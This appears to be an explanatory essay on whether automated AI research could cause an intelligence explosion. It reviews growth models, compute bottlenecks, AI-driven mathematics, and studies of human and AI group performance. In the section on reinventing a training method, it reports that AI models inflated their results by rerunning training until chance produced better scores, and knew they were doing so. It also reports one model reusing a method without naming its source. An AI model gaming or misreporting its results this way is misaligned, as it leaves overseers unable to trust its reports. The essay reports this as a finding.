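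Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research might well cause an explosion through better software alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that software progress would not accelerate by itself. Both can be true, because the condition for acceleration depends on whether the number of researchers is fixed. If it is, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find. If the number rises with *A*, progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as they do so slowly enough.

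The philosopher David Thorstad is much more sceptical. In a 2024 critique of the singularity hypothesis, he called sustained acceleration an extraordinary claim that needs far better evidence than its supporters have offered. He pointed to falling research productivity, bottlenecks, and fields such as computer chess, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained acceleration is a strong assumption, and note that friction in finite systems usually turns such growth into an S-curve long before anything becomes infinite. They add that nobody knows when friction would set in for AI research. Thorstad's arguments are good reasons to expect an explosion to end, but they don't show that it would end early.

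### Do more thinkers need more experiments?

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If every new idea needs a large experiment, most of the ideas from a million extra thinkers would have to wait for computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace computing. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how far companies switch from one input to the other when relative prices change. They assume a fixed stock of chips and an AI that can fully replace a human researcher, and ask when software alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

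| How well thinking replaces computing | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Well (σ above 1) | λ > β |
| Moderately (σ equal to 1) | (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing in research |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | β < 0, so ideas would have to get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, so on their account whether an explosion is possible depends almost entirely on σ. They estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 company-years of data. If research depends on the total amount of computing, σ is 2.58 and an explosion is possible. If it depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, σ is −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in their theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero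 would mean that research needs thinkers and experiments in fixed proportions.

The two answers differ because the largest models have grown faster than the price of computing has fallen. An experiment at the size of the best current model therefore costs far more than one at the size of the best model in 2014 did then, even though each operation now costs far less.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that each company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. A constant error in that fraction wouldn't affect the result, but a change in the true fraction over the years could badly distort it, especially for large experiments. In one of their checks, calculating the price of computing differently moved the estimate from above 1 to below it, from 2.58 to 0.89.

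How much faster research goes depends heavily on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. A researcher who can predict how an idea will work in a huge model from a test a thousandth of the size can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would need. Human researchers already do some of this, so AI would change the outcome only by getting steadily better at it. There may be a limit to how much better it can get. A study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements apparently help only at large scale, and a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually have no use for more such improvements.

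### Is AI progress already feeding itself?

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out whether AI companies have reached the point of acceleration. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Raising the index by one point requires algorithms to be about 15% more efficient. If λ/β is 1 and the extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, each improvement raises productivity enough to produce the next one.

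They estimate the actual gain at around 9% per point. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A newer model from the company scored 16 points higher than the one it released in February 2025, when the benefit was doubtful, and sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, and labour is only one input to research, so the true gain per point is probably smaller.

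The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate cited, λ/β rises to about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which estimate is right.

The index shows no acceleration yet. According to Epoch AI, the best score has climbed by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. A steady climb on this scale means exponential growth. But the companies are relying on AI more heavily. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

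AI may also speed up only some parts of AI development. If half the cost of training comes from steps that AI can't improve, cutting the other half to zero would only double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up until the steps AI can't improve make up most of the cost.

Other feedback loops could make up for a weak one. Davidson, Basil Halperin and two other economists published a general model in 2026 in which several fields of research help each other. Suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or chips speeds up research in its own field by 0.6% and in the other field by 0.5%. Acceleration from software alone would die out, because 0.6 is below 1. But when both improve by 1%, research in each field speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough for lasting acceleration. Higher revenue from AI can also pay for more chips. These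 loops are slower because they depend on new factories.

### Mathematics without a laboratory

In mathematics, fast thinkers never have to wait for an experiment. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in a six-month period of 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and at least 68 times the average rate of those years. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, in November with the company's Claude models.

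AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that conjectures notable enough for Wikipedia had a half-life of about 100 years before being settled, although the list is biased towards problems that people still remember. At that rate, settling 32 out of 100 would take about 56 years.

Much of the gain came from parallel work. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October posted 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the typical cost of a result at very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole list cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for exceptions.

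Problems on a list hardly depend on each other, so ten times as many copies can try ten times as many problems without communicating. λ for this kind of work is therefore close to 1. It is probably lower for a single deep problem. Kakaes reported for Quanta Magazine that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, and they can't all have been equally useful.

The growth equation includes the number of researchers but not their ability, which also affects the results. Leech and colleagues recall that five years earlier AI systems struggled with simple school word problems, and a billion copies of those systems would have made no progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, based on older estimates, that one point on the capabilities index is worth about 16 to 35% more copies. A year's progress of 14 points would then be worth 8 to 67 times as many copies.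 Even this understates the value of ability when a problem is completely beyond the weaker model.

Ideas may be getting harder to find in mathematics too. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who worries that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". But solving one problem can help solve others. One of OpenAI's October papers ruled out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might have been, and four other papers in the same batch cite it.

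Simple counts of solved problems can also mislead. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on a list of those posed by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but in some cases somebody had only found a solution that was years old. The problems in djbinder's ranking are far more famous, so overlooked solutions are less likely to have inflated that count.

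The burst of proofs shows that research can go dozens of times faster when it requires only thinking. It is much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't help anyone build a better model. People also have to understand the results before they can use them, and a hard proof takes them as long to understand as ever, unless they leave that to AI too. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for OpenAI's October results but had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

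### Reinventing a training method

AI has done much worse when the task was to improve AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way to train language models. The target was a recent human method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars, but no internet access, and had to do everything from thinking of ideas to analysing the experiments.

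GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results at equal training times. The improvement also seems to have come from older techniques that the model already had access to. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models then exaggerated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their working shows that they knew this would inflate the results. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Somebody therefore has to check every result, which adds to the share of the work that doesn't get faster. A computer can reject a false proof automatically, but a lucky training run looks just like a good one until somebody repeats it fairly.

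Lack of ideas was only part of the problem. The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without mentioning its source. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several experiments went badly.

One task is a small sample, and the comparison is harsh because the human method worked well enough to publish. A typical human team, given the same chips and starting without any ideas, might also have failed to match it. Recent models also score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

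The test still shows why the success in mathematics may not carry over quickly. Testing an idea for a training method takes at least one training run, and often several, because the results are noisy. A thousand more copies could have planned the runs more carefully, but the 3,000 hours of chip time would not have allowed any more runs.

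## When human groups do better than their best members

Adding people to a group nearly always adds working hours, but it doesn't always help the group find an answer that its best member would have missed. Each of the five views of AI includes an assumption about when it does. Voting is the easiest case to analyse because the members don't have to work together.

### Counting votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about votes between two options, one of them correct. Suppose every voter has the same chance *p* of being right, *p* is above one half, and one voter's mistake doesn't make anybody else's more likely. With an odd number *n* of voters, the chance that the majority is right is

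Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. Condorcet's theorem holds that this chance rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

If three voters each have an independent 60% chance of being right, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, about 61 are right on average and the number rarely falls as low as 50, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each of the 101 voters were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 98% of the time.

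These 101 voters easily beat their best member, but only because they are all equally good. If one of them were right 99% of the time, the group would do better to follow that person's judgment than to vote.

The theorem depends heavily on voters making their mistakes independently. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Voters who never speak to each other may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room, and any of these can lead them to make the same mistake.

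Suppose the evidence is sound in 80% of cases and misleading in the rest. Each voter is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 20% of the time when it is misleading, so each is still right 60% of the time overall. But a majority of 101 voters will be right in nearly all the sound cases and wrong in nearly all the misleading ones, so it will be right about 80% of the time, and adding another million voters would not improve on that.

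Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is the normal situation in court and on many expert panels. Adding jurors can correct misreadings of the evidence, but it can't make up for evidence that nobody collected. Kasparov's opponents on the World Team had a similar problem, since thousands of them saw little besides recommendations from the same four coaches.

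### Are some groups generally smarter?

Most groups talk before they decide, and some do this much better than others. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a single score for general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar score for groups, which they called *c*.

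The two studies included 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor, *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The correlation between *c* and the checkers result was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for the members' average intelligence and the cleverest member's intelligence were only 0.18 and 0.13 respectively, too weak to distinguish from chance in so few groups.

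The second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, gave similar results with an architectural design task in place of checkers. Woolley and colleagues then looked for traits that went with a high *c*:

| Trait of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Members' average intelligence | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the cleverest member | 0.19 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Members' average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes | 0.26 |
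| How unevenly members shared the talking | −0.41 |

The women in these groups were better than the men at reading emotions, which seems to explain most of the correlation with the share of women. The figure for talking comes from fewer groups, whose members wore badges that recorded who spoke.

Woolley and colleagues use "collective intelligence" (*c*) to mean a group's general ability across many tasks, which is different from outperforming its best member. A team could have the highest *c* in a study and still lose at checkers to one of its own members.

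### The dispute over *c*

The largest study in favour of *c* is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley. It pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor. How the members worked together predicted it best, followed by their individual skill and then the make-up of the group. However, Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out in *High-performing teams* (2024) that all 22 studies were the team's own and used the same family of tests. The pooled analysis left out published studies that used other tests, and the results of most of those studies conflict with its findings.

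Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, had already re-examined six earlier samples. They found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks, and suspected that groups making little effort had inflated even that small share. A group that makes no effort scores badly on everything, which looks the same in the data as low general ability. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this suspicion.

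Other critics accept that some groups are generally better but think this mainly reflects their members' intelligence. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 106 groups for a 2017 paper and found that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between them. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.65 between the intelligence of a pair's members and the pair's joint ability. The pairs worked only on problems with a single correct answer, unlike the groups Woolley's team tested. How equally the two members talked made no difference to how well a pair did, perhaps because a pair with one strong member does well to let that member lead.

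*c* has replicated poorly. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) collected the studies completed by late 2019. Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. Across eight samples, *c* correlated at 0.26 with groups' performance on a separate task. Members' average IQ correlated with performance at only 0.06 in the five samples that also measured it, but three earlier reviews, which covered many more kinds of team, had put that correlation at 0.28. On these numbers, a group's *c* score predicts its future work about as well as its members' average IQ does.

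Even supporters of *c* have complicated their model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the same 22 studies and found that memory, attention and reasoning form three separate factors beneath the general one.

AI agents mostly communicate in text, so it matters whether any of this depends on meeting in person. According to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, one factor explained 49% of the variation among groups that met face to face and 41% among groups that could only type. An independent study of 86 groups that worked by computer found no general factor.

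Both sides of the dispute can accept the finding that individual ability matters more when a problem has a definite answer. On more open-ended tasks, such as negotiation, how people work together seems to matter more.

### Two people and a bat and ball

The experiment by Blanchard and colleagues also gives some idea of where a group's gains come from. They put 210 Australian students into pairs, and each student answered questions both alone and with a partner. On every test, the pairs did better than the average of their two members. Blanchard and colleagues did not compare the pairs with their better members, and a pair could beat the average just by following its stronger member.

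A stricter benchmark is how often at least one member knows the answer. If each member of a pair is right 48% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong 27% of the time, so a pair that always recognised a right answer would score 73%. The real limit is somewhat lower, because both members tend to miss the same hard questions.

| Test | Average member alone | Pair | At least one member right, if mistakes are unrelated |
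|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions in arithmetic | 48% | 70% | 73% |
| Choosing a product by fixed rules | 58% | 74% | 83% |
| Australian geography | 71% | 75% | 92% |
| Diagnosing an invented virus from memory | 55% | 86% | 80% |

In one of the arithmetic questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but if a partner suggests five cents, anyone can add up the prices and see that it is right. Pairs scored close to the limit on this test, probably because only one member needed to know the answer.

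On geography questions, however, pairs did only slightly better than one person, although in many cases one of them must have known the answer. If one student thinks New South Wales has more people than Victoria and the other disagrees, neither can prove it without looking it up.

On the virus test, the pairs beat the limit. Students had three minutes to memorise how nine symptoms related to four forms of the virus, then diagnosed patients who each had two symptoms. Two people could remember different symptoms and put together a diagnosis that neither could have made alone. Practice may also have helped, since the students took the test in two versions. But people mean this sort of gain when they say a laboratory or a company is cleverer than anyone in it.

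### Can diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) ran a computer simulation, described in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, in which a team picked at random did better than a team of the best individual performers. This much-cited result suggests that a group should sometimes prioritize diversity over individual ability when choosing members.

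The simulation had 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value, and the aim was to find the highest value. Each problem solver was a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. It tried its steps in turn, moved whenever the new point had a higher value, and stopped when none of the three steps reached a higher value. In a team, the solvers took turns, each starting where the last had stopped, as *The Logic of Diversity* explains. Ten randomly chosen solvers did better on average than the ten that performed best individually. The same was true of teams of 20 and 40, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*.

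The mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated the simulation and got the same result. The example teams in her *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) make it much easier to understand. Together, the ten best solvers used only ten of the 20 possible step lengths, and three of them had the same steps, 6, 10 and 17, in different orders. One of the random teams used 19. A team gets stuck only where no member has a step that leads higher, so there were far fewer places where the random team could get stuck.

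Hong and Page also published a theorem, which Page later called as true as 1 + 1 = 2. It assumes that:

- no solver finds the best answer from every starting point;
- wherever one solver is stuck short of the best answer, some other solver can improve on it;
- one solver is better on average than all the others;
- extra copies of the same solver add nothing.

If all this holds, the full set of solvers working together always finds the best answer, while any number of copies of the best solver sometimes fails. Thompson objects that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It also depends on an odd way of picking teams. Suppose each roll of a die picks one of six solvers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, which produces a mixed team. After 10,000 rolls, the best 50 picks will all be copies of the same solver, and that team does worse than the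 mixed one. Thompson considers this irrelevant to hiring, because an employer can't hire several copies of the same applicant.

The owner of an AI model can run many copies of it, so the theorem fits a choice between many copies of the best model and a mixture of models better than it fits a choice between job applicants. But its assumption that copies all do the same work is too strict for AI. Thompson remarks that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, whereas AI agents can divide up the walls.

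Thompson also built teams with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, and they all did worse than the typical random team. The measure compares two lists of steps position by position, so it treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, even though a member using the second list can't help a member using the first, because both try the same steps.

Ability also matters unusually little in this simulation because the values are random, so a good solution gives no hint about where to find a better one. When similar solutions have similar values, as they do in many real problems, teams of the best solvers tend to beat diverse teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when. The models do support the more modest claim that a second expert adds little if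 both experts get stuck in the same places.

### Large and small teams in science

In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined nearly 20 million papers and about two million patents from several decades. Teams produced a growing share of the work in almost every field, and researchers cited team papers more often than solo papers. In science and engineering, a team's paper was about six times as likely as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations.

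This is fairly good evidence that teams do something individuals can't, but it is based on citations per paper, not per researcher. Ten scientists who write one famous paper together might have written several good ones separately. The evidence also doesn't show what the best member of each team would have done working alone with the same money and equipment.

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans looked at what kind of work teams do in a 2019 study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. (Evans later co-wrote the essay that predicts a social intelligence explosion.) They measured how far a paper replaced the work it built on. Let *i* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its sources, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only its sources. The paper's disruption score is

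*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

A score near 1 means that later researchers cite the paper but not its sources. A score near −1 means that they cite it together with its sources, as an addition to existing work. Small teams tended to disrupt, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Research topic explained only a small part of this difference. Most of it appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams.

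The study can't prove that size was the cause, because people may join a large team when they already know what they want to build. If it was, putting a million AI researchers on one project would be a poor way to get new ideas, and many small teams that seldom talk to each other might work better.

### The cost of talking

Large teams also spend more of their time on coordination. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in 1975 that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which became known as Brooks's law. New programmers have to learn the project from people who are already behind schedule, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

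Among *n* people, the number of pairs who might need to talk is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Five people form 10 pairs, 50 people form 1,225, and 1,000 people form 499,500. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair has to talk for 15 minutes a week. In a team of ten, each person spends a little over two hours talking, and the team has about 378 hours left for other work. The hours left for other work peak at 1,620 with about 80 people, when each person spends about half the week talking. Beyond that size, each new member reduces those hours, and a team of 161 would have none left.

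Companies limit who needs to talk to whom. If each of 1,000 employees except the chief executive reports to one manager, the company needs only 999 links. But every manager passes on a summary, which loses some information each time. Markets require even less communication, since traders can respond to a price without knowing who else is trading. Both solutions work best when people can do most of their own job without knowing the details of anyone else's. Brooks's warning still applies to a program whose parts all affect each other.

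### When groups gain

The studies of votes, pairs, simulations and teams point to five conditions that help a group beat its best member, though a group doesn't need all of them. Condorcet's voters, for example, have no special skills and never speak, but they do very well as long as their mistakes are independent. Researchers can check each condition for machines as well as people. For a fair comparison, they should give the best member as much total time or computing power as the group gets.

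- The task is separable, so members can work on different parts at the same time. The thing to measure is how much of the work has to wait for an earlier step.
- Members make independent errors. If two members give the same wrong answer much more often than chance would explain, adding more like them will help very little.
- Members have differing skills. Some of them should be able to solve problems, or parts of problems, that defeat the best member.
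- Members can check answers. A good test is how often the group adopts the right answer when only one member has found it.
- Communication is cheap. The share of time or computing power that goes on messages should stay small as the group grows, without the messages leaving out what other members need to know.

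## When groups of AI agents do better than one agent

Copies of an AI model meet some of the conditions for a good group much better than people do. Thousands can start work at once and read each other's results in seconds. But they all begin with the same knowledge and skills, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and Condorcet's voters do well only because their mistakes are independent. A group of copies also uses more computing power than one copy, and the main experiments comparing the two only partly control for this.

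### What a thousand copies are worth

Survey researchers have a similar problem. A pollster learns less about a city from ten members of one family than from ten strangers, because relatives tend to agree. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish published a formula for how much less, and it applies equally well to AI copies. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always go wrong together. Then *n* copies are worth

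*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, ten copies are worth 2.7 and a thousand are worth 3.3. Adding even more achieves almost nothing, since the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

The formula comes from how errors average out. If a single copy's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* uncorrelated errors has variance *v*/*n*. A correlation of ρ between the errors raises this to *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, because averaging does not cancel the error that all copies share.

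The correlation between copies' answers doesn't by itself determine the accuracy of a majority vote, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out. Suppose each of a thousand copies is right 60% of the time. On 30% of questions they all give the same answer, and on the rest they answer independently. Any two copies then have a correlation of 0.3, yet the majority is right about 88% of the time, because it is almost always right when the copies answer independently. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models a less favourable case, in which a shared influence sways every copy to some degree on every question. With the same individual accuracy and correlation, even an unlimited number of voters would be right only about 65% of the time, no more often than three independent voters.

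When copies of one language model answer separately and then vote, they differ only through the randomness in their choice of words, and their errors are correlated because some questions are harder for that model than others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as the number of copies grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. Voting therefore removes occasional errors but can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes. If the model's most common answer is right on 70% of questions, a million copies will score about 70%.

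### Different models, same mistakes

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may only mean that certain wrong answers are easy to mistake for the right one, for people as well as models.

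*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine models from seven developers were. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with the roughly 94% expected if the errors had been independent.

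Kohli found much the same on three other tests, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for a larger group:

| Task | Models voting | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| The same task with other sentences | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation of an event | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
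| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 9 | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Questions on Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The groups made 9 or 15 times as many calls as the best model, so giving both the same budget could only make the groups look worse. Voting is still useful because nobody can be sure which model is best without an answer key. In Kohli's main test, the vote beat a model picked at random, which would be right only 67.5% of the time on average.

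The errors of two models from the same company were only slightly more correlated (about 0.44) than those of two models from different companies (about 0.39). The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. This weakens Singer and Garzino Demo's hope that teams of different models will fail in different ways. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models had a higher average correlation, about 0.52, but that figure includes agreement on right answers.

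People seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models do. Kohli estimates that ten human answers to the same kinds of question were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the AI panel. The estimate is rough because it treats people as interchangeable and because a majority of the same people decided which answers counted as right.

### Copies that debate

Agents can also discuss a question before they vote. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested groups of up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each copy answered alone, then twice read the others' answers and revised its own. Judged by how much their final answers varied, 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones on difficult multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on maths problems. Teams that mixed three small models from different companies could reach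 between 1.8 and 2.9.

These numbers make debate look worse than it was, because agreement on a right answer also counts as a loss of independence. Accuracy is a better guide. On the maths problems, it rose from about 10% to 26% with debate, and to 28% when each copy saw only its own earlier answer before the vote. A right answer can win with far fewer than half the votes if the wrong answers are all different. Copies that read answers to unrelated problems gave final answers that varied about as much as those of copies that reread their own.

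So the copies apparently gained from taking a second look rather than from each other's ideas. A single agent can do that too, much as a reasoning model does when it argues with itself. Debate also needed at least ten times as many input tokens for each independent answer.

### Work that splits and work that doesn't

Voting and debate make every agent work on the same question, so the group can't divide up the work, which is its main advantage. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested agents that could. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, for a total of 260 combinations. In the simplest kind of group, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. The other kinds had a manager agent, discussion between equals, or both. The groups had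 at most four agents.

| Task | One agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The sixth task was to operate a computer by typing commands. Agents working separately scored 35%, almost the same as a single agent, but a group with a manager scored 28%.

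Financial analysis divides naturally into separate jobs. One agent can read news about regulation while another reads a company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and the manager then combines their findings. In the Minecraft task, an agent has to make an object from materials it already has. To make a stone wall, it looks up the recipe and puts six blocks in the right places. The groups had one agent look up the recipe and another check the materials, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used up effort that a single agent would have spent on the task.

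In this experiment, Kim and colleagues gave each system the same maximum number of steps, so each agent in a group had fewer steps than an agent working alone. That probably explains some of the loss in Minecraft, since an agent that runs out of steps can't finish a job that has to be done in order. But the groups also used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. The managed groups, which did best at financial analysis, used almost four times as many. A single agent with four times the tokens might have closed some of the gap, so the experiment doesn't prove that a group is better for the same amount of computing.

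Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The idea is reasonable, since a good agent leaves less for a group to improve. But the exact threshold is uncertain because it depends on an estimated effect of group size that can't be distinguished from zero. On office tasks, where one agent already scored 63%, groups that discussed the task as equals still did slightly better, though the other kinds of group did not. For software repair and typed commands, each combination covered only 20 tasks, so one extra success raised the score by five percentage points.

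In the experiment, agents working separately multiplied errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold in groups with a manager. These figures estimate the extra work that errors caused, not how often tasks failed. Groups typically failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as one agent.

### Paying for speed

A company may be willing to pay more if a group finishes sooner. If *n* agents together use *k* times as many tokens as one agent, and all of them write at the same speed without ever waiting, the job takes *k*/*n* times as long. For a group of four with the average token use that Kim and colleagues found, this gives:

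| Kind of group | Cost (one agent = 1) | Shortest possible time (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work separately | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Agents discuss as equals | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| One agent manages the others | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Management and discussion | 6.2 | 1.5 |

Four separate agents could finish in less than half the time one agent would take, for 60% more money. With a manager, the group would cost nearly four times as much and save almost no time. These are averages over very different tasks, and a manager could still be worth the cost in work like financial analysis, where the result is much better.

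Larger groups run into the problem that Brooks described for late software projects. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications. As teams grew to about eight agents, each agent used fewer tokens because it had less work to do. Beyond that size, each agent used more. The team's total token use rose across the whole range. If tokens per agent are a fair guide to working time, a team of about eight would finish soonest, and a larger team would be both slower and more expensive. Dividing the work differently could change the best team size, so eight is not a general rule for AI teams.

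### Two million agents and very few replies

All these groups had somebody to organise them. Li and colleagues tested whether a much larger group would organise itself by posting 2,158 extremely hard questions on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, and waiting for comments. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the models that most often power the network's agents, answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the questions correctly on their own. The discussions on MoltBook produced a correct answer to 0.14% of the questions.

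The agents mostly failed because they didn't reply. Only 35 of the questions got any comments, and the discussions reached the right answer on three of them. The two models working alone got five and seven of those 35 right. These differences are too small to show that discussion hurt, but there is no sign that it helped. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

Li and colleagues then made the task much easier. They posted 103 school maths problems and put some of the necessary facts in comments from different agents, so an agent had to read several comments to solve a problem. Ninety-three of the posts got no reply, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted a solution were correct. When the researchers asked agents only to continue a number sequence, 35 of 50 posts got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the rest gave the right next number.

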